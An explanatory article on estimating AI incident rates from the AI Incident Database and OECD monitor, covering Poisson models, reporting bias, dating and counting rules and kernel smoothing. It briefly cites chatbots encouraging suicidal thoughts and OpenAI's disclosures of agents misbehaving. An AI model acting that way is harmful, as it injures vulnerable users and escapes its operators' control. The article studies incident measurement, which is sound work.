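# Estimating how often AI incidents happen from incomplete databases: Poisson rate models and reporting bias

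## Incident rates, Poisson processes and what a database sees

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. Examples include a driverless car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm setting off a market crash and a false facial recognition match putting an innocent person in jail. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from news stories. People often cite the totals as a measure of how much harm AI does, but a database holds only some of the incidents that happen, and that share can change from month to month.

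The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), where human editors review submissions; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news stories automatically; and the AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection that covers controversies as well as incidents. In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The AIID accepts near-harms as incidents, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a hazard.

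The AI Incident Database (AIID) has been adding records faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists just over sixty new records for June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. The 2026 edition lists 148 for May to July 2026, or 49 a month. By mid-November 2026, the record numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828, which works out at about 60 a month since July. Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, warns against taking his batches as evidence that AI has become more dangerous, because they partly reflect what he happened to research in those months. Headlines tend to read rising totals that way. For example, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented a near-doubling of one observatory's reports between June and July as a sign of growing risk.

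### A Poisson process with a changing rate

Let λ(t) be the occurrence rate: the expected number of incidents happening per unit of time at time t, whether or not anyone records them. The standard model for event times with such a rate is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, and two properties define it. Counts in intervals that do not overlap are independent of each other. The count N in an interval from a to b follows a Poisson distribution whose mean m is the area under the rate curve:

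m = ∫ₐᵇ λ(t) dt  and  P(N = k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

The Poisson model suits events that have very many opportunities to happen but a tiny chance of happening each time, such as harmful chatbot replies or robotaxi crashes. It works less well when one incident triggers others, as when fraudsters copy a scam that worked.

Suppose that incidents happen at a rate of 2 a month at the start of a year and that the rate rises linearly to 4 a month by the end. With t in months, λ(t) = 2 + t/6, and the expected total for the year is the area under this line, 24 + 12 = 36. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the standard deviation is 6, and totals from about 24 to 48 would not be surprising. The expected count is 2.08 in January and 3.92 in December, so the chance of a month with no incidents falls from e^(−2.08), or 12%, to e^(−3.92), or 2%.

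In practice λ is unknown and the incident times t₁, t₂, … are the data. To score a candidate curve against them, cut the period from 0 to T into slices so thin that none holds more than one incident. A slice of width δ contains an incident with a probability of about λ(t)δ and stays empty with a probability of about e^(−λ(t)δ). Multiplying over all the slices, taking logarithms and dropping a constant gives the log-likelihood:

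ℓ(λ) = Σᵢ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

Barrack and Preston (2017), in *Classification and clustering for observations of event time data*, start from this formula to fit smooth rate curves to data such as the times of shop transactions. A higher λ at the incident times increases the sum, but a higher λ anywhere increases the integral, which is subtracted. The best curve is therefore high where incidents are frequent and low where they are sparse. If λ is constant, the formula reduces to n log λ − λT for n incidents, which is largest when λ is n/T, the average number of incidents per unit of time.

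We can also use the formula to estimate how much evidence a few dozen incident dates provide. The rising line above and a flat rate of 3 a month both have an integral of 36, so they differ only in the sum. An incident on the first day of the year adds log(2/3) = −0.41 to the rising line's advantage, one at midyear adds nothing, and one on the last day adds log(4/3) = 0.29. If the rate really does double over the year, the rising line's expected total advantage is only 0.67. The data are then typically about twice as likely under the rising line as under the flat rate, which is weak evidence for such a large change.

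Chance variation is proportionally smaller in larger counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives AIID totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, or about 19 and 30 a month, with the caution that the totals for past years keep changing. If both totals are Poisson counts with the same mean, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √(233 + 362), or 24. The actual difference is 129. Chance is a poor explanation for a difference that large, so the rate at which incidents enter the AIID did rise.

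### From harm to record

An incident has to pass through several stages before it adds one to a total. Mengesha and colleagues list six:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that an AI system played a part.
3. Recording: someone writes it down, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
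6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

Some incidents pass all six almost automatically. When an American chatbot produces something shocking, screenshots spread within hours and the company issues a statement. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can see the pattern, nobody has the money to pursue it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

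Other events are detected and recorded but never disclosed. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that leading AI companies had counted tens of thousands of incidents with their AI agents, few of which had become public. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so databases might have excluded many of them as out of scope even if they had been disclosed. The law does little so far to make incidents public. The EU and California require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither regime requires publication.

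Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of people. Atherton explained to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of those. The AI Incident Database's contributor table credits Atherton himself with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors together come second with 156. A change in the hours one editor works could plausibly affect the totals.

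The recording probability p(t) is the chance that an incident happening at time t ever enters the database. It is the product of six probabilities, one for each stage, each conditional on the incident having passed the earlier stages. Small changes across the stages can therefore change p a lot. If every stage lets through 80% of the incidents that reach it, p is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If every stage improves to 90%, p is 53%, and the database records about twice as many incidents even though they happen at the same rate.

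### The thinning theorem

Keeping some events of a process and dropping the rest is called thinning, and Poisson processes survive it. Suppose that incidents form a Poisson process with rate λ(t) and that a database records each of them independently with probability p(t). The thinning theorem states that the recorded incidents then form a Poisson process too, with the rate

μ(t) = p(t) λ(t)

Here μ(t) is the recorded rate, which counts incidents by the date they happened, not the date an editor entered them. The missed incidents form a Poisson process with rate (1 − p(t))λ(t), independent of the recorded one. So, given the rates, an unusually high number of recorded incidents in a month does not suggest that an unusually high number went unrecorded.

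The proof for a single interval with constant p takes one line. Let the number of incidents be Poisson with mean m, and let K be the number that the database records. Summing over all the totals n that could have produced k records gives

P(K = k) = Σₙ≥ₖ [e^(−m) mⁿ / n!] × [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = e^(−pm) (pm)ᵏ / k!

because the factorials n! cancel and the terms in n − k add up to e^((1−p)m). The result is a Poisson distribution with mean pm.

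Any method for estimating the rate of a Poisson process therefore works on a database, but it estimates μ, the recorded rate. Suppose incidents occur at a constant rate of 4 a month for a year while the probability of recording each one rises linearly from one half to one. The recorded rate then rises from 2 to 4 a month, as in the earlier example, with the same expected total of 36 and the same 12% chance of an empty January. We cannot use the incident dates alone to tell this case from one in which the database records every incident and incidents really do become twice as frequent.

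The theorem applies only if each incident enters the record independently of the others, but editors sometimes add related incidents together. In 2026, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. At least fifteen of the 148 new records from that summer concern Kosovo, with incident dates from August 2025 to May 2026. They entered the database together because of a single decision about where to look. Batches like this make counts more variable than they would be under a Poisson model.

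Recording probabilities also differ between kinds of incident, but this is a smaller problem for the theorem. If the kinds are independent Poisson processes, each one thins separately and the sum is still Poisson. The overall p(t) is then an average weighted by how common each kind is, so it can change even if editors and journalists work exactly as before. For example, if a database records 60% of deepfake scams and 10% of discriminatory hiring decisions, and scams grow from half of all incidents to three quarters, p rises from 35% to 47.5%. The mix in the AIID has shifted. Booth notes that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

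### Exposure and harm per use

The occurrence rate itself has two parts. Exposure, E(t), is the amount of AI use that could have led to an incident, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per unit of exposure, h(t), is the expected number of incidents for each mile or conversation. With λ(t) = E(t)h(t), the recorded rate becomes

μ(t) = p(t) × E(t) × h(t)

Mengesha and colleagues describe the same three factors: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Because the factors multiply, a rise in the count shows only how much their product rose. The AIID total for 2025 was 55% higher than for 2024. If AI use doubled in that time and the probability of recording an incident stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%.

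Whether AI has become "more dangerous" therefore depends on who is asking. A victims' charity planning its caseload needs λ, the total amount of harm, while a parent wondering whether a chatbot is safe enough for a teenager needs h.

Total harm and the rate of harm per exposure can move in opposite directions, as they appear to do in a case that Mengesha and colleagues worked through. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm as the number of those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15%, along with figures on how well its models respond. The researchers extrapolated from both to all US chatbot traffic. They estimated 4 million such conversations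 in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million were harmful. Exposure tripled and total harm grew by a factor of 1.7, while the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

These are rough figures. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their simulation gave a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per use had fallen, and 10% that both had risen. The remaining runs showed no clear trend.

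The AIID's entries on this subject grew faster than the estimated harm. Excluding safety tests and stories that bundle many cases together, the researchers found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. If recorded cases tripled while exposure tripled and harm per use fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, the recording probability must have risen by a factor of 3 / (3 × 0.56), or 1.8. This figure is unreliable because the entries mostly concern suicides and self-harm, whereas the harm estimate counts bad replies, so the 1.8 also includes any change in how often a bad reply leads to injury. The counts are also so small that, even with equal rates in both years, six or more of the eight cases would fall in 2025 about one time in seven.

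For most kinds of AI there are no usage figures even of this quality. One possible substitute is the volume of AI news. The OECD says on the monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The summary of a talk on the monitor, the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, describes incidents as stable relative to all the AI-related events the monitor detects. Dividing by news volume probably removes some of the growth in journalists' interest, and perhaps some of the growth in use. But news volume also includes coverage of product launches and funding rounds, and a boom in those would lower the share even if every AI system were doing more harm per use than before.

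## Building the list of incident dates and a log of recording changes

Estimating μ(t) requires a list of incident dates, and no database supplies one ready to use. The AIID's date field mixes dates of harm with dates of lawsuits and news stories. One record may represent a single crash or thousands of victims, and editors add old cases whenever they search for them. Before fitting a curve, an analyst has to decide which date to use for each incident and what counts as one incident, and find out how recording changed over the period.

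### Which date to use

Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has three different dates. Prosecutors in Taipei allege that a romance scam ring began creating dating profiles in 2022 and used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A news agency reported the indictments on 2 September 2026, and the AIID's home page listed the case in mid-November. Counting by entry date instead of incident date would move the case from 2022 to late 2026. The dates are much closer for simpler events. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, and the home page listed the crash five days later.

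The incident date records when harm happened, so it is the right choice for estimating μ(t) or λ(t) and for testing whether a product launch or a new law changed either. The first-report date marks when the public could have known, so it depends on the habits of journalists, courts and company press offices as well as on the harm itself. The entry date mostly measures editors' output and is a poor guide to harm, but it is worth keeping alongside the other two because nobody can measure the recording delay or correct for reports that have yet to arrive without it.

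The first-report date and the entry date take some work to extract. Editors attach several reports to a record and choose one as the baseline, but it need not be the earliest, according to Atherton and McGregor (2026) in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The first-report date is therefore the earliest publication date among all the attached reports. Record numbers help to estimate the entry date. They run roughly in the order in which editors create the records, so each of Atherton's round-ups places a block of numbers in a known quarter. Comparing two saved copies of the database narrows the date further.

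Some incident dates are really report dates, which editors use when they don't know when the harm happened. Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference: the date of the harmful event, then the first harm in an ongoing episode, then the earliest event in a connected series. If none of these is known, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of the baseline report. For example, the New York Times' lawsuit accusing the AI company Perplexity of copying its articles is dated 5 December 2025, although the alleged copying must have started earlier. Incident 1419 concerns fake images from Ireland's 2024 election campaign but is dated 16 February 2025.

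Fallback dates, such as the date of a lawsuit or recall, move incidents later, sometimes by years, and bunch them around court filings. To account for this, the analyst can add a column that marks which kind of date each record has. Under the guide, editors should explain a lawsuit or recall date in their notes, so the analyst can find this information there. If the estimated curve changes shape when the analyst leaves out the fallback dates, its original shape was partly due to the timing of legal events.

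### Rough and missing dates

Some dates are guesses at a month or a year. Of the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July 2026, 144 have a date, and 18 of those dates fall on the first of a month, compared with about five if incidents were spread evenly over the calendar. Two of the 18 fall on 1 January 2020, as does the date of the Quantum AI investment scam, which Atherton describes as originating "around 2020". In a model that uses daily counts, these three incidents would appear as a spike on that day.

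It is better to store the earliest and latest possible date for each incident. A case dated only "2020" gets a range from 1 January to 31 December. The analyst then draws a random date from each range, estimates the rate curve, and repeats this a few hundred times to see how much the curve varies. Drawing evenly across the range assumes a constant rate. In the earlier example, where the rate rises from 2 to 4 a month over a year, 21 of the 36 expected incidents fall in the second half, so a case with an unknown date should land there 58% of the time.

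For dates on the first of a month, the range is usually that month, so monthly counts do not change. But some of these are the actual dates of the incidents. For example, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Eighteen records are few enough to check by hand.

Four of the 148 summer records had no date when the round-up came out, compared with one of the 108 from the previous November to January. Dropping them has the same effect as lowering p(t) by about 3% in the summer quarter and 1% in the earlier one. The effect is small here, but it would matter if the undated share kept growing. The first-report date gives a latest possible date for the incident, and a fresh download may include the missing date because editors keep revising old records.

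### What counts as one incident

Counting news reports instead of incidents is an easy mistake. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports attached, or about five each, so a chart of reports mainly shows how much coverage each incident received. Editors are supposed to attach later articles, lawsuits and recalls to the existing record. When two records describe the same event, editors retire one number and redirect it to the other, so the highest record number can overstate the number of incidents.

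*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant" because some AI systems produce many similar incidents. A variant is a new incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harm. Editors may still give it a full record if merging would hide that it involved different places or people. Ten similar failures could become ten records, or one record with nine variants. A rate estimate should count all ten either way, because each failure did its own harm at its own time.

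The database also contains entries that combine several events and are hard to split. Incident 1300 has a single date in December 2025 but covers at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. The harm has no clear start or end, so this choice also affects the date.

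The choice of what to count can greatly change a trend. In the self-harm case study by Mengesha and colleagues, two matching AIID records for 2024 represented two harms, while the 12 for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of records grew sixfold, the estimated number of harms grew at least five-thousandfold, and the number of individual cases tripled.

A total dominated by one record is also too unstable to show a trend. Suppose 12 records arrive in a year, 11 with one victim each and one with 10,000. If the records follow a Poisson process, the count of 12 has a standard deviation of about √12, or 3.5. Adding the squares of the victim counts gives an estimate of the variance of the total number of victims. The total of 10,011 then has a standard deviation of about 10,000, because it depends almost entirely on whether the one large record arrived.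 It is usually better to estimate how often incidents happen first and describe their sizes separately.

Campaigns can be counted twice, because Atherton and McGregor's rules allow a coordinated scam to have one record for the whole operation and further records for episodes within it. For example, the Quantum AI scam has its own record, Incident 1236, while Incident 1207 covers fake investment videos of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, which Atherton counts as part of the same scam. One workable rule is to count each separately documented episode once and keep campaign and bundle records in a second list. A campaign with no separate episodes on record stays in the main list as one incident at its start date. Whichever rule is used, it has to be the same for every year.

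### How the collections are compiled

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with a retrospective search. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant used links that two earlier collectors had assembled to find keywords, ran a series of Google searches, and opened promising results from the first three pages. Incidents from before the database's public launch in November 2020 therefore mostly entered it because they were famous enough to rank highly in a search years later. An analyst should either start the curve after the launch or give the earlier years a different recording probability.

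The database then grew from fewer than 100 incidents at launch to slightly over 400 in December 2022, and McGregor and colleagues wrote that it had more than doubled in 2022 alone. According to the database's blog, its parent organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, recruited its founding staff that year. In August it announced multilingual reporting. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, so it can explain almost none of the year's growth. The new staff are a more likely cause of at least some of it.

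Today anyone can submit a report, and an editor decides whether it describes a specific event, involves an identifiable AI system and shows real harm or a near miss. The editor also considers whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. Benchmark failures, ordinary outages and warnings about possible future harm are normally excluded. Editors need a lot of judgement to apply these rules, and small, unannounced changes in how strictly they do so can alter p(t).

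The OECD's monitor has no such bottleneck. It takes news articles from Event Registry, a commercial news feed, and groups those about the same event before listing it as an incident or a hazard. The total on the OECD's page rose from about 14,650 incidents and hazards in early May 2026 to about 18,100 in October, an increase of nearly 700 a month and more than ten times the AIID's pace.

Automation removes the dependence on one editor's hours, but the recorded rate can still change for other reasons. The feed can gain or lose news outlets, and the OECD can replace the software that sorts the articles. If it applied a new classifier only to new articles, the recorded rate would jump on the day of the change. If it also reprocessed the archive, the whole history would shift at once. The monitor's dates also appear to be closer to first-report dates than to incident dates, because they follow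 the news coverage. For example, an incident from the spring may be dated to October, when the news reported an arrest.

The AIID's totals for past years keep changing, so an estimate is reproducible only if the analyst saves the downloaded file and records the download date.

### Why entry dates mislead

Atherton's quarterly round-ups list the incident date of every new record, so we can see how many were recent. The table counts the incidents that happened in the same quarter that editors added them.

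| Quarter | Records added | Happened in the same quarter | Happened earlier | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 48 | 53 | 0 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 62 | 45 | 1 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 45 | 64 | 0 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 56 | 88 | 4 |

Between the winter and summer quarters of 2026, additions rose by 37%, from 108 to 148. Incidents added in the same quarter they happened fell by 10%, from 62 to 56, while additions of older cases rose by 43, accounting for the whole increase. A chart by entry date would show AI harm climbing steeply in the summer, even though most of the records added then described events from before May.

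Part of the growth came from deliberate searches. Between February and April, Atherton ran "concentrated searches" of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and Southeastern Europe. At least 12 of that quarter's records concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and ten of those describe events from before February, going back as far as December 2023. The later search of Kosovo's local press added 15 records, seven of older cases and eight of incidents within the summer quarter, so one editor's decision to search there raised even the same-quarter figure from 48 to 56.

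Kosovo accounts for only a small part of the 43 extra older cases. Atherton also mentions working through autonomous-vehicle incidents and chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier. The summer list includes older crashes and traffic obstructions involving Waymo and Zoox robotaxis, along with 2025 court filings with invented citations.

The 10% fall could be chance, so it is not evidence that AI became safer. If both same-quarter counts are Poisson, their difference has a standard deviation of √(62 + 56), or 11, and the actual difference is 6. The change also depends on the starting point. Measured from August–October 2025, same-quarter incidents rose by 17% and additions by 47%. The four same-quarter counts are compatible with a constant rate.

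They are also incomplete. An incident on 2 May had three months to get into the summer round-up, while one on 28 July had three days. Atherton notes that several late-July incidents involving AI agents missed the cutoff. An editor who spends a week on old Kosovan news also has less time for this week's stories, which could lower the same-quarter count even while incidents increase. The comparison is fairer if it counts only incidents recorded within a fixed time of happening, such as 30 days. A full table of incidents by recording delay makes this possible.

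### A log of recording changes

The dates alone cannot separate p(t) from λ(t), so an analyst needs outside information about when recording changed. The most useful form is a dated log that the analyst writes before looking at the curve, because it is too easy to find an explanation for every bump afterwards.

The log needs two date columns, one for when each change took place and one for the incident dates it affects. A reporting law affects incidents that happen after it takes effect, but a search campaign in spring 2026 can raise the recording probability for incidents from 2023. A spline model can represent the law as a step at its starting date, and for the search it would need a temporary increase over the incident dates the editor searched.

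| When | Change | Incident dates affected | Likely effect on recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | AIID opens to the public | From 2020 | More incidents that never became famous |
| March–August 2022 | First staff, then multilingual reporting | Mainly from 2022 | More of every kind, then more from non-English sources |
| December 2022 | Variants introduced | From 2022 | Fewer separate records for repeated failures |
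| June 2025 | US crash-reporting order narrowed | From June 2025 | Fewer minor crashes |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for the largest general-purpose models | From August 2025 | More serious incidents reach regulators, few reach the public |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | From 2026 | The same, for the largest developers |
| February–April 2026 | Balkan news search | Mostly 2023–2025 | More deepfake adverts and political fakes from the region |
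| May–July 2026 | Kosovo news search | August 2025–May 2026 | More manipulated election media |
| Autumn 2026 | AI companies disclose agent incidents | Mostly May–June 2026 | More cases from companies that publish |
| October 2026 | New AIID editorial guide | Mainly from October 2026 | Possibly more records per campaign |
| 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | From 2027 | More safety incidents reach the state |

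The AI Incident Database publishes some direct measures of recording effort that can supplement such a log. Its *Apps and Summaries* page links to a daily calendar of submissions, split by submitter, and a chart of the gap between incident dates and first reports. The calendar shows when a busy contributor started or stopped, but it is an imperfect measure of recording effort because submissions also rise when there is more to submit.

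New reporting laws may change public databases less than one would expect. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the EU AI Act and SB 53 cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. Deepfake scams and invented legal citations, which are common in the AIID, would rarely qualify. Neither law requires publication. The EU's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The log should use the date a duty actually begins, not the date in the original law. A bill such as H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 to prepare for federal incident reporting, belongs on a watch list until it passes.

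The American crash-reporting order has a more direct effect, because the road-safety agency NHTSA publishes the reports it collects. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The June 2025 amendment dropped driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. If someone compares totals from before and after that month without applying the narrower rule to both periods, part of any apparent drop in crashes will come from the rule change.

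Lawsuits can both reduce and increase the number of recorded incidents. McGregor argues that a company's written record of harms can become evidence against it in court, which discourages the firms that know most about AI failures from documenting them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. But lawsuits also make old incidents public. A suit filed in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a Colorado man's suicide, and the AIID recorded the incident under the date of his death in November 2025. More litigation could therefore reduce voluntary disclosures but add records of harms that have an identifiable victim and a lawyer willing to take the case.

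Voluntary disclosure contributed very little until autumn 2026. The AIID had begun tagging companies' official responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few of them in the database by May 2025. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Any that qualify for the AIID will look like an autumn surge if they are counted by entry date. Counting by incident date instead raises the early-summer totals, but only for OpenAI, which chose to publish.

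Companies have logged tens of thousands of agent incidents internally, so the AIID's count could become sensitive to how many they publish. Suppose they have logged 20,000 and publish 1% of them. That would be 200 cases, more than half of the AIID's total for 2025. If editors accepted a quarter of those, the database would gain 50 records, about as many as it now adds in a month.

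## Estimating the rate with kernels

### Histograms and their bins

The simplest way to estimate a rate from a list of incident dates is to use a histogram, dividing the number of incidents in each bin by the bin's width. As with the constant rate earlier, this average maximises the log-likelihood within each bin. Leskow and Rózanski (1989), in *Histogram maximum likelihood estimator in the multiplicative intensity model*, derived the histogram this way and proved that it converges to the true rate as data accumulate. The bins are essential because, if the curve could take any shape, the likelihood would be highest for one with an infinitely tall spike at each incident and zero everywhere else.

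The estimated rate depends on where the bins start. Suppose a database records seven incidents in a 30-day window, on days 2, 5, 9, 11, 12, 20 and 26. With five-day bins starting on day 1, day 10 falls in the bin for days 6 to 10, which holds one incident, so the estimated rate is 0.2 incidents per day. If the bins start two days later, day 10 falls in the bin for days 8 to 12, which holds three, and the estimate is 0.6.

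The number of bins matters too. Chen and Schmeiser (2018), in *MISE-Optimal Grouping of Point-Process Data with a Constant Dispersion Ratio*, estimate a histogram's squared error, up to a constant, from the counts alone. For a Poisson process with N events in k equal bins holding C₁, …, Cₖ events, their score is

k(2N − ΣCⱼ²)

and the best k has the lowest score. The seven incidents score −35 with one bin, −30 with two, −15 with three and +18 with six. One bin wins, so these data do not justify drawing anything but a flat line.

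That is common with small counts. For a smooth rate, the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the expected number of events, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many incidents. In the earlier example, with 36 incidents and a rate that rises from 2 to 4 a month over a year, a single average for the whole year has exactly the same expected error as separate averages for each half.

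### The kernel estimator

A kernel estimator avoids the choice of where bins start by centring a window on whatever time t is of interest and giving nearby incidents more weight than distant ones:

μ̂(t) = (1/h) Σᵢ K((t − tᵢ)/h)

Here h is the bandwidth, not the harm per use h(t) from earlier. The kernel K is a symmetric hump with an area of one. A common choice is the Epanechnikov kernel, K(u) = ¾(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, which gives no weight to incidents more than h away from the time being estimated. With this kernel, the formula replaces each incident with a hump of area one, 2h wide and 0.75/h tall, and adds up the humps.

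Ramlau-Hansen (1983), in *Smoothing Counting Process Intensities by Means of Kernel Functions*, derived this method from the cumulative rate, Λ(t). For a single Poisson process, the obvious estimate of Λ(t) is a step function that rises by one at each event. Smoothing it with a kernel gives it a usable slope, which is the estimated rate. Diggle (1985), in *A Kernel Method for Smoothing Point Process Data*, adapted the method from probability density estimation and added a correction for the ends of the observation period.

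Take day 10 of the example with h = 5. Four incidents lie within five days of it:

| Incident | Distance from day 10, divided by h | K |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Day 9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Day 11 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Day 12 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The weights add up to 2.07, so the estimated rate is 2.07/5, or 0.414 a day. For a Poisson process, the sum of the squared weights divided by h² estimates the variance of this rate. Here that is (0.72² + 0.72² + 0.63²)/25 = 0.057, which gives a standard error of about 0.24. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range from just below zero to about 0.89 a day. Bootstrap bands show such lopsided uncertainty better.

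Over the whole month, the curve peaks at about 0.43 incidents a day around day 9 and falls to 0.10 on day 17. It looks like a burst of incidents followed by a lull, although a constant rate of 0.23 a day had the best histogram score.

### The edges of the window

On day 2, the weights are 0.75 for the incident that day and 0.48 for the one on day 5, which gives a rate of 1.23/5, or 0.246 incidents a day. This is too low because part of the kernel covers time before the window opened, when the database could not have recorded anything. The share of the kernel inside the window is the area under K from −0.4 to 1, which is 0.784. Dividing by this share raises the estimate to 0.314 incidents a day.

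Analysts can instead divide each incident's hump by the share of that hump inside the window. The estimated rate on day 2 is then 0.287, and the area under the whole curve is exactly seven, the number of incidents. This version suits an analyst who wants the curve to agree with the published total.

At the end of the window half the kernel is missing, so an uncorrected curve shows about half the true rate, which a reader could easily mistake for a recent improvement in safety. Dividing by the share of the kernel that remains fixes most of the problem, but *GetDist* (2019), which describes a software package for smoothing simulation output, points out that a bias remains wherever the curve slopes at the edge. The bias arises because the estimate for the last day uses only earlier incidents. With an Epanechnikov kernel their average age is 0.375h, so if the rate rises in a straight line, the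 corrected estimate equals the rate that long ago. For the rate that climbs from 2 to 4 a month, a six-month bandwidth gives an expected value of 1.8 at the end of the year without correction and 3.6 with it.

Rates that rise over time are hard to estimate with kernels. In simulations, *Semiparametric Spatial Point Processes* (2024) found that edge bias became extremely large when events were concentrated near the boundary, so it used splines instead. AI incident databases have a similar concentration, because most of their records are from recent years, near the end of the observation period.

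A linear boundary kernel removes the remaining slope bias. Near an edge it multiplies K by a straight line, a + bu, choosing a and b so that the weights still have an area of one and their average signed distance from t is zero. On day 2 this changes the estimate from 0.314 to 0.284. On day 30 it gives an impossible rate of −0.18 a day, because the only incident within five days, on day 26, receives a negative weight. Even with plenty of data the method is noisy, because at the edge its variance is about 7.5 times that of the ordinary kernel in mid-window. Simple division only doubles the variance, so it is usually the safer choice for small counts.

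These corrections all assume that recording is complete up to the last day, so they do not add incidents that have happened but have not yet reached the database.

### Bias, variance and the best bandwidth

Away from the edges, two approximations describe the error of an Epanechnikov estimate:

bias ≈ 0.1 h² μ″(t)  and  variance ≈ 0.6 μ(t)/h

The second derivative μ″(t) measures how sharply the rate curves. At a peak it is negative, and the kernel averages in lower values from both sides, so the estimate is too low. In a trough it is positive, and the estimate is too high. Where the rate follows a straight line, the errors from the two sides cancel. A wider window lowers the variance because it contains more incidents, but doubling the bandwidth h quadruples the bias.

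Brooks and Marron (1991), in *Asymptotic optimality of the least-squares cross-validation bandwidth for kernel estimates*, add the squared bias to the variance over the whole window. The total error has one part proportional to h⁴ and another proportional to 1/h, where h is the bandwidth, and the best bandwidth is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of events. Halving the best bandwidth therefore requires 32 times as many incidents. They also note that the choice of bandwidth usually matters far more than that of the kernel.

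### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

The best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the unknown rate, so it has to be estimated. Least-squares cross-validation starts from the integrated squared error, ∫(μ̂ − μ)² dt, and expands the square. The term in μ² is the same for every bandwidth and can be dropped. The term in μ̂² can be calculated directly. Only the cross term, −2∫μ̂μ dt, involves the unknown rate, and the incidents themselves supply an estimate of it, because they occur at rate μ. The score to minimise is

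CV(h) = ∫₀ᵀ μ̂(t)² dt − 2 Σᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(tᵢ)

where μ̂₋ᵢ is the estimate made without incident i. Leaving it out is necessary because each incident would otherwise add 0.75/h to the curve at its own date. The second term would then reward ever smaller bandwidths, and the score would always favour a row of spikes.

With edge correction by division, the seven incidents have a score of −0.1 at h = 5, −0.7 at h = 10 and −0.9 at h = 15. As h grows, the curve flattens and the score approaches −1.2. A constant rate therefore has the best cross-validation score, as it did with the histogram, and the burst around day 9 came from choosing h = 5.

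*Histogram binwidth and kernel bandwidth selection for the spike-rate estimation* (Shimazaki and Shinomoto, 2009) describes the same behaviour in recordings of nerve cells. If the rate fluctuates only moderately and data are few, the optimal bandwidth becomes infinite, and any shape a researcher draws is spurious. An infinite bandwidth means there are too few incidents to estimate how the rate changes, but it does not prove that the rate is constant.

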